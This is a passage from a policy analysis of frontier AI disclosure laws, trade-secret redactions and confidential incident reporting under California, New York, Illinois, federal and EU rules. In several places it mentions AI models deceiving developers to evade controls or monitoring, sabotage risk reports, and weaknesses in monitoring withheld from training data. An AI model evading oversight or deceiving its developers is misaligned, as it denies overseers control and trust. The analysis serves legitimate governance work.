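| A half-decade range, such as 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| A figure accurate to within 30% | 0.27 | 2.9 bits |
| A figure accurate to within 10% | 0.087 | 4.5 bits |

Each additional bit halves the remaining range. The 30% line matches the accuracy the European Commission accepts in developers' estimates of training compute.

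Several coarse disclosures can add up to a fairly precise one. Anthropic also told Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, and Anthropic paid about $2 per chip-hour for H100 chips, the training took roughly 1.8 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The rival in the illustration would get 1 bit from the statement about the threshold alone, and about 2.3 bits from the two statements together. This estimate is crude, since Anthropic may have used other chips or paid a different price, but a rival could probably make a better one.

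Bits are a poor measure of commercial value, though. A compute figure accurate to within 1% would give the rival 7.8 bits, over 3 more than a figure accurate to within 10%, but the extra precision is unlikely to change a company's plans. A developer that confirms a new training method still works at full scale gives only a single yes-or-no answer, but that could save a rival from spending $100 million to find out.

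The number of bits a disclosure gives a rival also depends on what the rival already believes. If everyone in the industry has seen a company's data centers and assumes that its newest model took far more than 10^26 operations to train, the company reveals almost nothing by confirming it. The California report's question about what competitors already know is therefore a better guide to the harm than the figure's precision.

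### Training-data summaries

AB 2013, the California law that xAI is challenging in court, is a test case for how little detail a summary can contain. xAI's summary lists broad groups of sources, which is close to the top row of the data table above. If nobody challenges the summaries that xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have posted, they may become the standard in practice for how much detail is enough.

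Some of the law's questions will probably yield little information, even if companies answer them honestly. For instance, if a reader is already 95% sure that a frontier developer uses copyrighted material, a "yes" gives only 0.07 bits of information. A "no" would give 4.3 bits, but few developers could probably give that answer.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for the summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. The level of detail required varies by question. For the amount of text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle box is 10,000 times the lower limit. The model with 400 billion parameters from earlier sections, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would be in the top box, probably with most of its competitors.

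The template is much more demanding about data that a developer has collected from the web. The developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, with a shorter list for small companies, so the owner of a large news site can check whether the site is listed. A rival can read the list too, but it doesn't learn how the developer filtered the pages or how often it used them in training. The developer also says whether it has signed commercial licenses with rights holders, but need not name them.

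This design seems better than AB 2013's because it requires detail where a particular group of people can use it. It still does little for the owner of a small website outside the top 10%.

#### Three disclosure fallacies

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds three gaps between what laws like these promise and what they deliver. The researchers do not oppose transparency in principle, and one of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also a lead author of the California report.

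The first is a specification gap: the law requires information that cannot achieve the law's purpose. Shen and colleagues distinguish documents that describe data from access to the data themselves, and everything they list under AB 2013 is description. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book learns nothing useful from a statement that the data include copyrighted works.

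The novelist could learn it through what they call membership access, in which someone submits a document and is told whether it is in the training data. This is very coarse, since each answer gives at most one bit of information, but it tells her what she needs to know. It would work less well for short or common passages, which may appear in many places. A rival could also submit thousands of documents to map the dataset, so a developer would have to limit the number of queries per person or require proof of ownership.

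The second is an enforcement gap. Outsiders who can use only the finished model find it extremely hard to check a description of its training data, because a model can memorize a text without reproducing it. If a developer releases some of its data, researchers have methods for testing whether it trained on that data. Proving that it left something out is much harder unless they already know what to look for. Shen and colleagues think complaints may have to come from consumers, or from workers and data vendors who know that a published statement is wrong.

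Coarse wording makes disclosure rules even harder to enforce. A statement like "our data come mainly from the web" says so little that it would be hard to prove wrong. LASST compared AB 2013 to a food label in the xAI case, but Shen and colleagues use American nutrition labels as an example of how difficult such rules are to enforce.

The third is an outcome gap, in which companies comply but nothing else changes. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research on 18 disclosure policies, which found that public disclosures are often ineffective and sometimes counterproductive, partly because of poor information and loopholes. They also cite scholars who found that most people neither understand nor use the information that such laws produce.

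This last point counts less against frontier safety disclosures than against consumer labels. Few people will read a training data summary before choosing a chatbot, but a handful of journalists and researchers who read a safety framework closely may be enough to embarrass a company that breaks it. The framework still has to be specific enough for them to compare it with the company's conduct.

Shen and colleagues see two ways to close the specification gap. Laws could require more detailed disclosure, or researchers could find ways to verify claims while revealing less.

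### What companies say when they can choose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 scores the California report used, shows how much companies tell the public when answering most of the questions is voluntary. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them out of 100. The questions cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports about their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six.

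The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies revealed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They usually reported safety evaluations but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models.

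The average had been 58 in 2024. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, or about half, and Mistral's fell by 37. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The researchers had also changed many of the questions and added new companies, so these falls don't prove that companies became that much more secretive. But some of the change is real. AI21 Labs published a model's training compute (6 × 10^23 operations) in 2024 but no compute figure in 2025.

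Wan and colleagues think the large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking, which fits this explanation. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other companies, and its secrets may be worth less to the leading developers than Google's.

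#### Why Google withheld its compute figure

The index asked for compute to only one significant figure, such as 5 × 10^25, but Google declined to answer for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Stanford CRFM, Google argued that competitors could learn about its approach by combining the figure with the model's parameter count, architecture and a summary of its training data. Google added that exact numbers could also help attackers.

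An answer to one significant figure is more precise than it sounds. An answer of 5 × 10^25 means the true figure is between 4.5 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25, so it is accurate to within 10%. In the illustration above, an answer to one significant figure gives a rival about 3.3 to 5.4 bits of information, depending on the digit.

Google is also right that a rival could learn more by combining the answers. The questionnaire also asks for parameters and data size to one significant figure, and any two of compute, parameters and data size give the third. Even the answer about energy could reveal the compute. The index's sample answer divides 5 × 10^25 operations by the efficiency of the chips and rounds the result to 1 × 10^4 megawatt-hours. A rival who knew the type of chip could reverse the calculation and get 3.7 × 10^25, which is only about a quarter too low.

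But this argument justifies withholding only some of the answers. Google could have published its compute and kept the number of parameters and the amount of data secret. The usual formula also works less well for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token and a rival would need to know how many. Google could also have given a range, although the index would not have awarded a point for it.

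Google's other answers suggest that companies need to give a reason for each question they decline to answer. Google would not disclose what the model cost because competitors might learn about its research investments and product plans, which is a recognizable trade secret argument. It refused to name its main data sources on security grounds, saying that attackers could use the details to plant harmful material in the data. That worry is reasonable for a full list of web pages but much less so for the share of the data that is computer code. Google gave no reason for withholding the size of its dataset.

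### One number for progress

Some recent disclosures reduce a company's progress to a single number. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* found that AI was not significantly accelerating the company's AI research as a whole. The company also uses an internal index to track what its models can do.

Publishing the trend in such an index can give the public important information without revealing how Google builds its models. But the trend could also mislead, because Google chooses the tasks. A steady rise might mean steady progress or tasks that have become too easy to show a jump in capability. To interpret the trend, outsiders would need to know what the tasks are, how much each one counts and whether Google has changed them.

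OpenAI published a more standard measure the following month. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower numbers being better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measured on its internal source code.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

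Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that these figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Pachocki published them anyway because the need for shared safety measures seemed more urgent, and proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

OpenAI revealed a good deal about its research by sharing a short list of numbers, without describing any technique. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress over that period must therefore have come from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. The loss then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. A rival would want to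 know this when deciding where to spend its research budget.

There are some doubts about the curve. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect the comparison, and it acknowledges having only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

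#### Kaplan's objections

In December Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

First, loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists some of the evidence, with scores from a broader capability index:

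| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Second, a developer can change the number by changing how it trains or tests the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

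Third, a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

The third objection is about limits, so it does not apply to publishing the figure. The second is also weaker for disclosure alone, since a company has less reason to manipulate a number that has no legal consequences. But the first is serious whether the figure is used to set limits or only disclosed. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. The uncertainty is large, from 35% to 75%, and closed models may be different. If the estimate is roughly right,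 someone who followed only perplexity would miss about half of the progress.

Readers also cannot use these figures to rank companies, because each developer measures loss with its own code. They can compare only how fast the curves fall. To supplement loss, Anthropic proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. oaoage reports that it intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Several imperfect numbers would be harder to misread than one, though competitors would also learn a little more from each.

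### When a summary gives the method away

All these methods assume that a developer can leave out the valuable part. The efficient safety test Hattingh describes is different, because a rival could rebuild it from its basic idea, which a company can't obscure by rounding as it could a number.

Suppose a developer discovers that a model's answers to one unusual kind of question reliably predict whether the model could help someone make a virus. The discovery cuts testing time from three months to an afternoon. Anyone who learned the kind of question could reproduce the test within a week, so even a one-sentence summary would reveal the method.

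The developer can keep the test unpublished and still report whether the model came out above or below the danger threshold. The public would then know whether the developer had to apply its safeguards, but not whether the test was any good, so a reassuring result would be little evidence that the model is safe.

The company could improve on this by publishing the quick test's track record. If it had run both the quick test and the slow one on 20 older models, it could report that the two agreed on 19 and that the quick test wrongly cleared the other. Readers could then judge how far to trust the quick test without learning how it works. The evidence would be weaker for a new model that differs a lot from the older ones, and the company might have chosen the 20 models to make the test look good.

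The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of its written procedure, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document. When it later released the procedure, readers could use the hash to confirm that the company had not rewritten the test after seeing the results. The hash would not show that the test was sound.

Coarse disclosure alone would not be enough for a high-stakes decision. Someone outside the company would also have to see the method. A track record and a hash would still give the public some reason to trust that person's conclusions.

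If the test is as good as the company believes, secrecy also makes people less safe by keeping it from other developers, who should all be using it. A government could buy the method and share it. Agreeing on a price would be awkward, because the government could not judge the test without learning the idea, and would then have little reason to pay. The two sides would need a confidentiality agreement before bargaining.

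## Redactions and who checks them

If a passage would reveal a trade secret even in vaguer terms, the developer can remove it. The California, New York and Illinois laws all allow this and let the developer make the first decision about what to remove.

### The life of a redaction

Suppose the company in the virus example decides to release its model in California. It is a large frontier developer, so it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. The draft includes two pages on the extra training the testers gave the model, and the company does not want its rivals to read those pages.

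Someone at the company marks the two pages for redaction. Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the redaction must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The act does not define a trade secret, so the company applies the general legal test to its own pages.

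At this point only people inside the company can object. If employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, SB 53 protects them when they tell the attorney general. The testers who wrote the two pages would probably qualify. Illinois copied these protections, but New York's act does not have them, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

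A company that redacts its published report must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the report. It might write, "We removed two pages on how we trained the model before testing it, because competitors could use the method to improve their products." Readers would then know what kind of information is missing and could ask whether competitors really lack it. If the company writes only "We removed confidential business information," readers learn almost nothing. The shorter version may still be lawful, because SB 53 requires a description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and a company can always say that a fuller description would have revealed the secret.

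A researcher or a rival can complain about a redaction in a published report but cannot sue over it. In California only the attorney general can bring a case, and the New York and Illinois acts also rule out private lawsuits. The attorney general would have to argue that the report was not a "compliant document", a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. Only large frontier developers face these penalties. Smaller ones can redact without that risk, though their reports are short and contain little worth redacting.

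The attorney general could also use SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the two pages showed that the testers had skipped the hardest problems, and the company had described the testing as thorough in the rest of the report, it would risk liability under the ban. But the attorney general would first have to learn what was on the pages.

The company must keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require it to show anyone the text in that time, although an attorney general who had already opened an investigation could probably demand it. The bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in 2025 would have made developers keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Under the final laws, a company could destroy the two pages after five years even if the model were still in use.

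### Leaving a passage out

The company could avoid all of these steps by never putting the two pages in the report, since a developer has to justify a redaction but not a decision to write less. SB 53 asks for "summaries" of risk assessments and a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects. A short and rather vague document may satisfy both requirements.

Any redaction rule is limited in what it can achieve, because if lawmakers made redactions much harder to defend, some developers would probably publish vaguer documents with no redactions. New York's law offers slightly more protection against this because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while the California and Illinois laws leave out the words "in detail".

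The federal FRONTIER Act addresses the problem more directly, but only in the assessment reports that IVOs would write about the very largest developers. The bill treats material moved to a confidential annex like a redaction, so the public version has to describe and justify what it leaves out.

### How the laws compare

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which has different rules for three kinds of document.

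| Law and document | Permitted grounds | Required explanation | Who receives the full text | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, framework and transparency report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Character and justification, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit | Nobody automatically | No set procedure; the attorney general can sue |
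| New York, same documents | Same as California | Same as California | Nobody automatically | Same as California |
| Illinois, same documents | Same as California | Same as California | A private auditor, from 2028 | Same as California; the auditor can report a breach but not reverse it |
| FRONTIER Act, same documents | California's grounds plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Character and justification | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and a private auditor | No set procedure; the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general can sue |
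| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit report | Same as the row above | Same as the row above | Apparently no official | Same as the row above |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, privacy | Character and justification, including for omitted material | The Under Secretary, and the US attorney general on request | The Under Secretary reviews disputed redactions within 30 days |

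The extra federal ground could matter a great deal because a frontier AI framework is mostly an account of how a company prevents catastrophic risks. A developer could argue that nearly any passage concerns its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The state laws also require a redaction to be necessary, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar test for IVO reports. For frameworks and transparency reports, the House bill requires only that a redaction protect one of the listed things. The Under Secretary may issue standards for the justifications and could use them to discourage the broadest claims.

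A third Illinois text, the separate bill SB 3444, would allow "appropriate redactions" where necessary to maintain a model's security and integrity and to protect trade secrets.

New York's final law gives officials less access to developers' unredacted protocols than the version the governor signed in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the signed version required developers to make these protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The amended act dropped this requirement. The state could recover some of that access, because the new office that runs the act can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is uncertain whether that power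 extends to collecting redacted passages.

### Audit reports with gaps

The auditor will be the first outsider in Illinois with a right to read the removed passages. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to identify possible auditors before the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction clause, so an unnecessary redaction would be a breach, which the auditor should report if it is material.

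But the developer may then redact the audit report before sending it to the state. Suppose the auditor writes that the developer had no good reason to remove the two pages on training, and describes the method to explain why. The developer could lawfully remove the explanation if the method was a trade secret, and might try to remove the criticism with it.

DLA Piper points out that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to an unredacted audit report. Yet the Illinois General Assembly exempted such reports from public records requests if an agency has one. Legislators seem to have expected agencies to get the full report sometimes.

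The FRONTIER Act has an odder version of this gap. A developer that redacts its framework or a transparency report must send the Under Secretary the full text. But it sends only a redacted copy of the yearly audit report, and an official who asks for access gets the same redacted copy. An official could therefore read all of the company's commitments without seeing all of the auditor's findings on whether it kept them.

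The bill could also be read to entitle the Under Secretary to the full audit report, because its general rule on redactions covers any report that a developer publishes under the transparency section, including the audit report. But courts usually let a specific provision prevail over a general one, and the audit provision uses the word "redacted". The clause closely follows the Illinois wording, so this may be a drafting accident, which Congress could fix in one sentence.

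The FRONTIER Act's auditor also has a narrower job than Illinois's. The federal audit covers the developer's compliance with its own framework, but not with the rules on redaction. The auditor would see the redacted passages but would not be asked whether they should have been redacted.

IVO reports would get much closer scrutiny. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, before the developer could redact anything. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction in the public version was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full report in private. The public could not ask for a review, and the bill does not specify what would happen if a redaction failed one. A developer that left such a redaction in place would probably face a penalty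 of up to $1 million a day.

### Hattingh's two criticisms

Hattingh's 2025 article examined draft bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois and found two faults in their redaction clauses. First, a developer can lawfully withhold a fact the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, as long as the fact is a real trade secret. Second, nobody checks doubtful trade secret claims, so a developer can use them to hide merely embarrassing information.

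None of the three final state laws addresses the criticism about real secrets. All three treat a trade secret the same way whether it concerns a cheaper training schedule or the only evidence that a safeguard fails. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers keep such a secret from the public, although at least one official would normally know it.

The state laws have in some ways become worse at dealing with untested trade secrecy claims. Hattingh complained that the drafts outside California let officials request the full text but did not require them to, or say what they could do with it. New York and Illinois then removed even the right to request it. Illinois kept its auditor, which partly addresses the problem, but Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a close dispute over trade secrecy. That doubt still seems reasonable,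 since the auditor must also assess the company's whole safety program. The FRONTIER Act does better because it gives the Under Secretary the full text automatically, and its treatment of IVO reports is better still.

Hattingh's first remedy is a public-interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact that information to protect public safety or national security. Legislators could list items that always stay exempt from disclosure, such as model weights.

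In the virus example, this exception would probably not force the company to publish its laboratory records, which it could withhold on safety grounds anyway. The company might have to say that it trained the model further before testing and roughly how much difference the training made. The exception would matter more for the quick safety test in the previous section, whose basic idea is the entire secret. The public might learn too little from a track record, in which case the developer might have to reveal the idea.

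Some laws already limit secrecy in this way. Hattingh cites a California code that excludes certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks, which can require disclosure of safety information even if it is a trade secret. Under a proposed federal law on AI liability, developers who want its legal protection could redact only trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product. This rule is stricter than Hattingh's because it would expose any safety-related secret, including one the public did not need.

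Hattingh's second remedy is a procedure for challenging redactions:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general compares the reasons with the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general disagrees, the developer can defend itself or suggest another way to give the public the information.
4. The developer releases the updated document.

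Legislators could make the reviews optional or compulsory, decide how strong the developer's case has to be, or assign the reviews to an independent body. Hattingh thinks the exception matters more than the procedure, partly because of its effect on later takings claims. But the exception would do little to catch bad redactions without the procedure, because the developer would still decide whether the public needed to know.

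### What chemical and fracking rules suggest

Governments already challenge trade secret claims in other industries. Hattingh's examples are the federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking, in which drillers pump fluid underground to release oil and gas. In both cases, a company that wants to keep a chemical secret may have to show why the chemical qualifies as a trade secret. Under the chemical rules, members of the public can also petition to have a claim challenged.

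Letting the public petition for a review of redactions would help in AI, because a researcher who specializes in biology tests might quickly notice a suspicious gap in a long technical report that officials might miss. The FRONTIER Act would let only officials ask for a review, even of an IVO report that the public can read. Public petitioners would still have to argue without seeing the missing text, so petitions would work only if the law also required developers to provide a useful description of what they removed.

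Hattingh gives no figures for how often anyone challenges these claims or how often the challenges succeed, so the precedents show that a procedure is possible but not that it works well. Oregon's drug-price law is a warning, because the state had never used the law's public-interest exception to publish a trade secret. An AI law might avoid this problem by requiring the attorney general to review every redaction and explain each decision.

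### Objections that developers could raise

Developers could object that giving more people access makes leaks more likely. An office that held the secret methods of every leading AI company would be a more attractive target for spies than any one of the companies. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to limit access to reports on incidents and on the risks of internal use, but this requirement does not cover the full texts of redacted frameworks and transparency reports. The bill exempts IVO reports from public records requests but does not exempt those texts, although federal law already has a general exemption for trade secrets.

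This is a good reason to limit copying of the redacted passages, but not a very good reason to keep everyone from reading them. Officials could read them at the developer's office, under the same restrictions on notes and copies that Illinois and the FRONTIER Act already allow for auditors.

The workload of reviewing redactions should be manageable. If ten large frontier developers each published a framework and six transparency reports a year, with ten redactions in each document, there would be 700 redactions to review. At half a day each, one person would need 350 working days, or about a year and a half. These numbers are invented and a contested case could take much longer, but Oregon has to deal with far more companies and products. Hattingh adds that the public-interest exception would place no burden on a developer in most cases, because it would matter only when the developer could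 not find another way to inform the public.

A more serious problem is that a developer cannot tell from a phrase like "reasonably inform the public" whether a particular secret is safe. Publication, unlike redaction, cannot be undone, so a developer would want a court to hear the dispute first. Hattingh includes a chance to be heard in the procedure but does not mention a right of appeal.

The exception could also give some developers less reason to spend money on safety tests, because they might have to publish a better test but could keep a cheaper training method secret. The effect may be small, since developers also want good tests for their own use. Lawmakers could reduce it further by accepting an independent reviewer's opinion of a test instead of requiring the developer to publish the method, at least until rivals had caught up.

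### Redactions in 2026

The clearest examples so far come from Anthropic. The contents list of its February 2026 risk report, which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, includes an item called "[Appendix redacted]". The list does not give the appendix's subject, but the next appendix covers the security of model weights.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the same risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, using a version that contained five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR (2026) also received the unredacted version of a separate report that month on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and discussed the redactions in its review.

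In an earlier case, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage and found that Anthropic's published reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. This is useful evidence because METR could compare the public and unredacted versions, but it covers only one report, which Anthropic had chosen to let METR see. METR later gave a similar assurance about a study of four developers, stating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

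rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic withheld details of weaknesses in its monitoring from the report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This security reason, unlike a commercial one, is fairly convincing, since a future model could learn from its training data how to avoid being monitored. But the redactions also prevent the public from judging how serious the weaknesses are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also redacted an incident, which its own model, Claude, had read and judged. Claude's judgment of what its developer keeps secret is a weak substitute for an outside reader's.

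The state redaction clauses probably do not apply to any of these reports, because Anthropic publishes them under a voluntary policy and has a separate framework to comply with SB 53. But California's ban on misleading statements is broader than its redaction clause and would cover a voluntary report that misled readers about catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect, so throughout 2026 California's attorney general has been the only state official able to challenge a redaction under these laws. The people who compared Anthropic's public and private texts worked for METR, not for a government.

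The voluntary policy, unlike the statutes, includes the idea that a company that withholds more from the public should have to show more to an outside reviewer. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redactions and outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an earlier version linked the two by requiring an independent reviewer to examine a report if it was "significantly redacted" and the model was "highly capable", which was a very high bar.

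The weakness is that Anthropic decided whether its own report was significantly redacted. The Next Web notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee it, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not asked for one. A legislature could make the rule firmer, for instance by requiring an outside review whenever a developer removes the results of a catastrophic-risk test or the description of a safeguard, however short the passage.

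## Confidential reporting to governments

Redaction affects only the documents that developers must publish. Developers must also send some information directly to officials, who keep it confidential. Much of this information concerns how companies use their own models internally. Customers and researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but the public cannot examine a model that only the company's staff use, and may not know it exists.

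### What officials receive

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, frontier developers send confidential reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must also report each critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can report possible incidents too (Governor of California, 2025).

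SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

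This definition is narrow. If a foreign spy agency stole the weights of the model in the virus example, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft unless it resulted in death or injury. Illinois copied the definition, and MultiState describes the definitions in all three state laws as nearly identical. The FRONTIER Act drops the death-or-injury condition for both stolen weights and loss of control.

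| Law | Deadline for an incident report | Who receives it | Must the developer report a theft of weights that hurts nobody? | First yearly report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No | By January 1, 2027 |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not | 2028 |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | The state's emergency agency and the attorney general | No | By January 1, 2029 |
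| FRONTIER Act, July text | Same as Illinois | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | Yes | By January 1, 2028 |

California, Illinois and the federal bill also give developers 24 hours to tell the police or a similar authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the summaries. Illinois has the same rules, and the FRONTIER Act would apply the need-to-know rule to incident reports as well. California's attorney general or emergency office may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The clause allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries.

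SB 53 requires the emergency office to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. Illinois's act doesn't require review of the summaries either, so an official in either state could apparently file every summary without reading it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would fix this by requiring the Under Secretary to review each report a developer submits.

Developers also have some control over when they report. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the office in writing. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary would have to agree to a different schedule.

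The public gets very little of this information. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that California's emergency office must start issuing anonymized yearly reports on critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027. The reports need not cover the internal-use summaries, so they might omit even a full year of alarming ones. Under the federal bill, the yearly totals would go to Congress and the president.

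The FRONTIER Act would also keep confidential some information that the state laws make public. A developer's published framework would not have to cover how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, although it would still have to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. A developer that deployed a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could also delay publishing its transparency report, as long as the Under Secretary received the report on time.

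#### The EU's confidentiality rule

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request the technical documentation that providers keep. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers. They must also keep the data secure and delete any they no longer need. The duty of confidence has exceptions, including one for whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Deleting data limits what a hacker could steal, but investigators might need those data if an accident happens years later.

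### What to disclose about internal models

SB 53 does not specify what an internal-use summary must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for developers to answer. Its definition of internal deployment includes any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. Most earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use.

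Their questions cover four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how the model is related to the company's released models, how it scores on a few public benchmarks, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
- **Use:** what tasks the model does, how long it works without a person steering it, and how much of its work on training new models a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to make the model fool the monitors.
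- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it would respond to worrying behavior.

Charnock and colleagues would have developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. A sudden rise in the share of computing, for example, could be a sign that AI is taking over a company's research, which the public has reason to know. But exact figures could reveal the company's research strategy and push its rivals to speed up. The developer could publish a rough figure and report the number of chip-hours in confidence. It could also tell officials immediately that an internal model is a new version of an existing product, and tell the public a little later.

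This is a sensible division, but it seems too cautious about autonomy. Charnock and colleagues would publish the kinds of task a model does, but treat details of its autonomy as more sensitive. Yet they ask only whether models generally work alone for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Such a coarse answer would help a rival very little, and the public would learn a lot from it about how closely the company supervises its AI. They accept that no arrangement can fully remove the risk that some answers will harm a developer's reputation.

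Under one proposal, developers would report new benchmark scores to governments after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This is better than a fixed quarterly schedule, under which a big jump in ability the day after a report could go unreported for almost three months.

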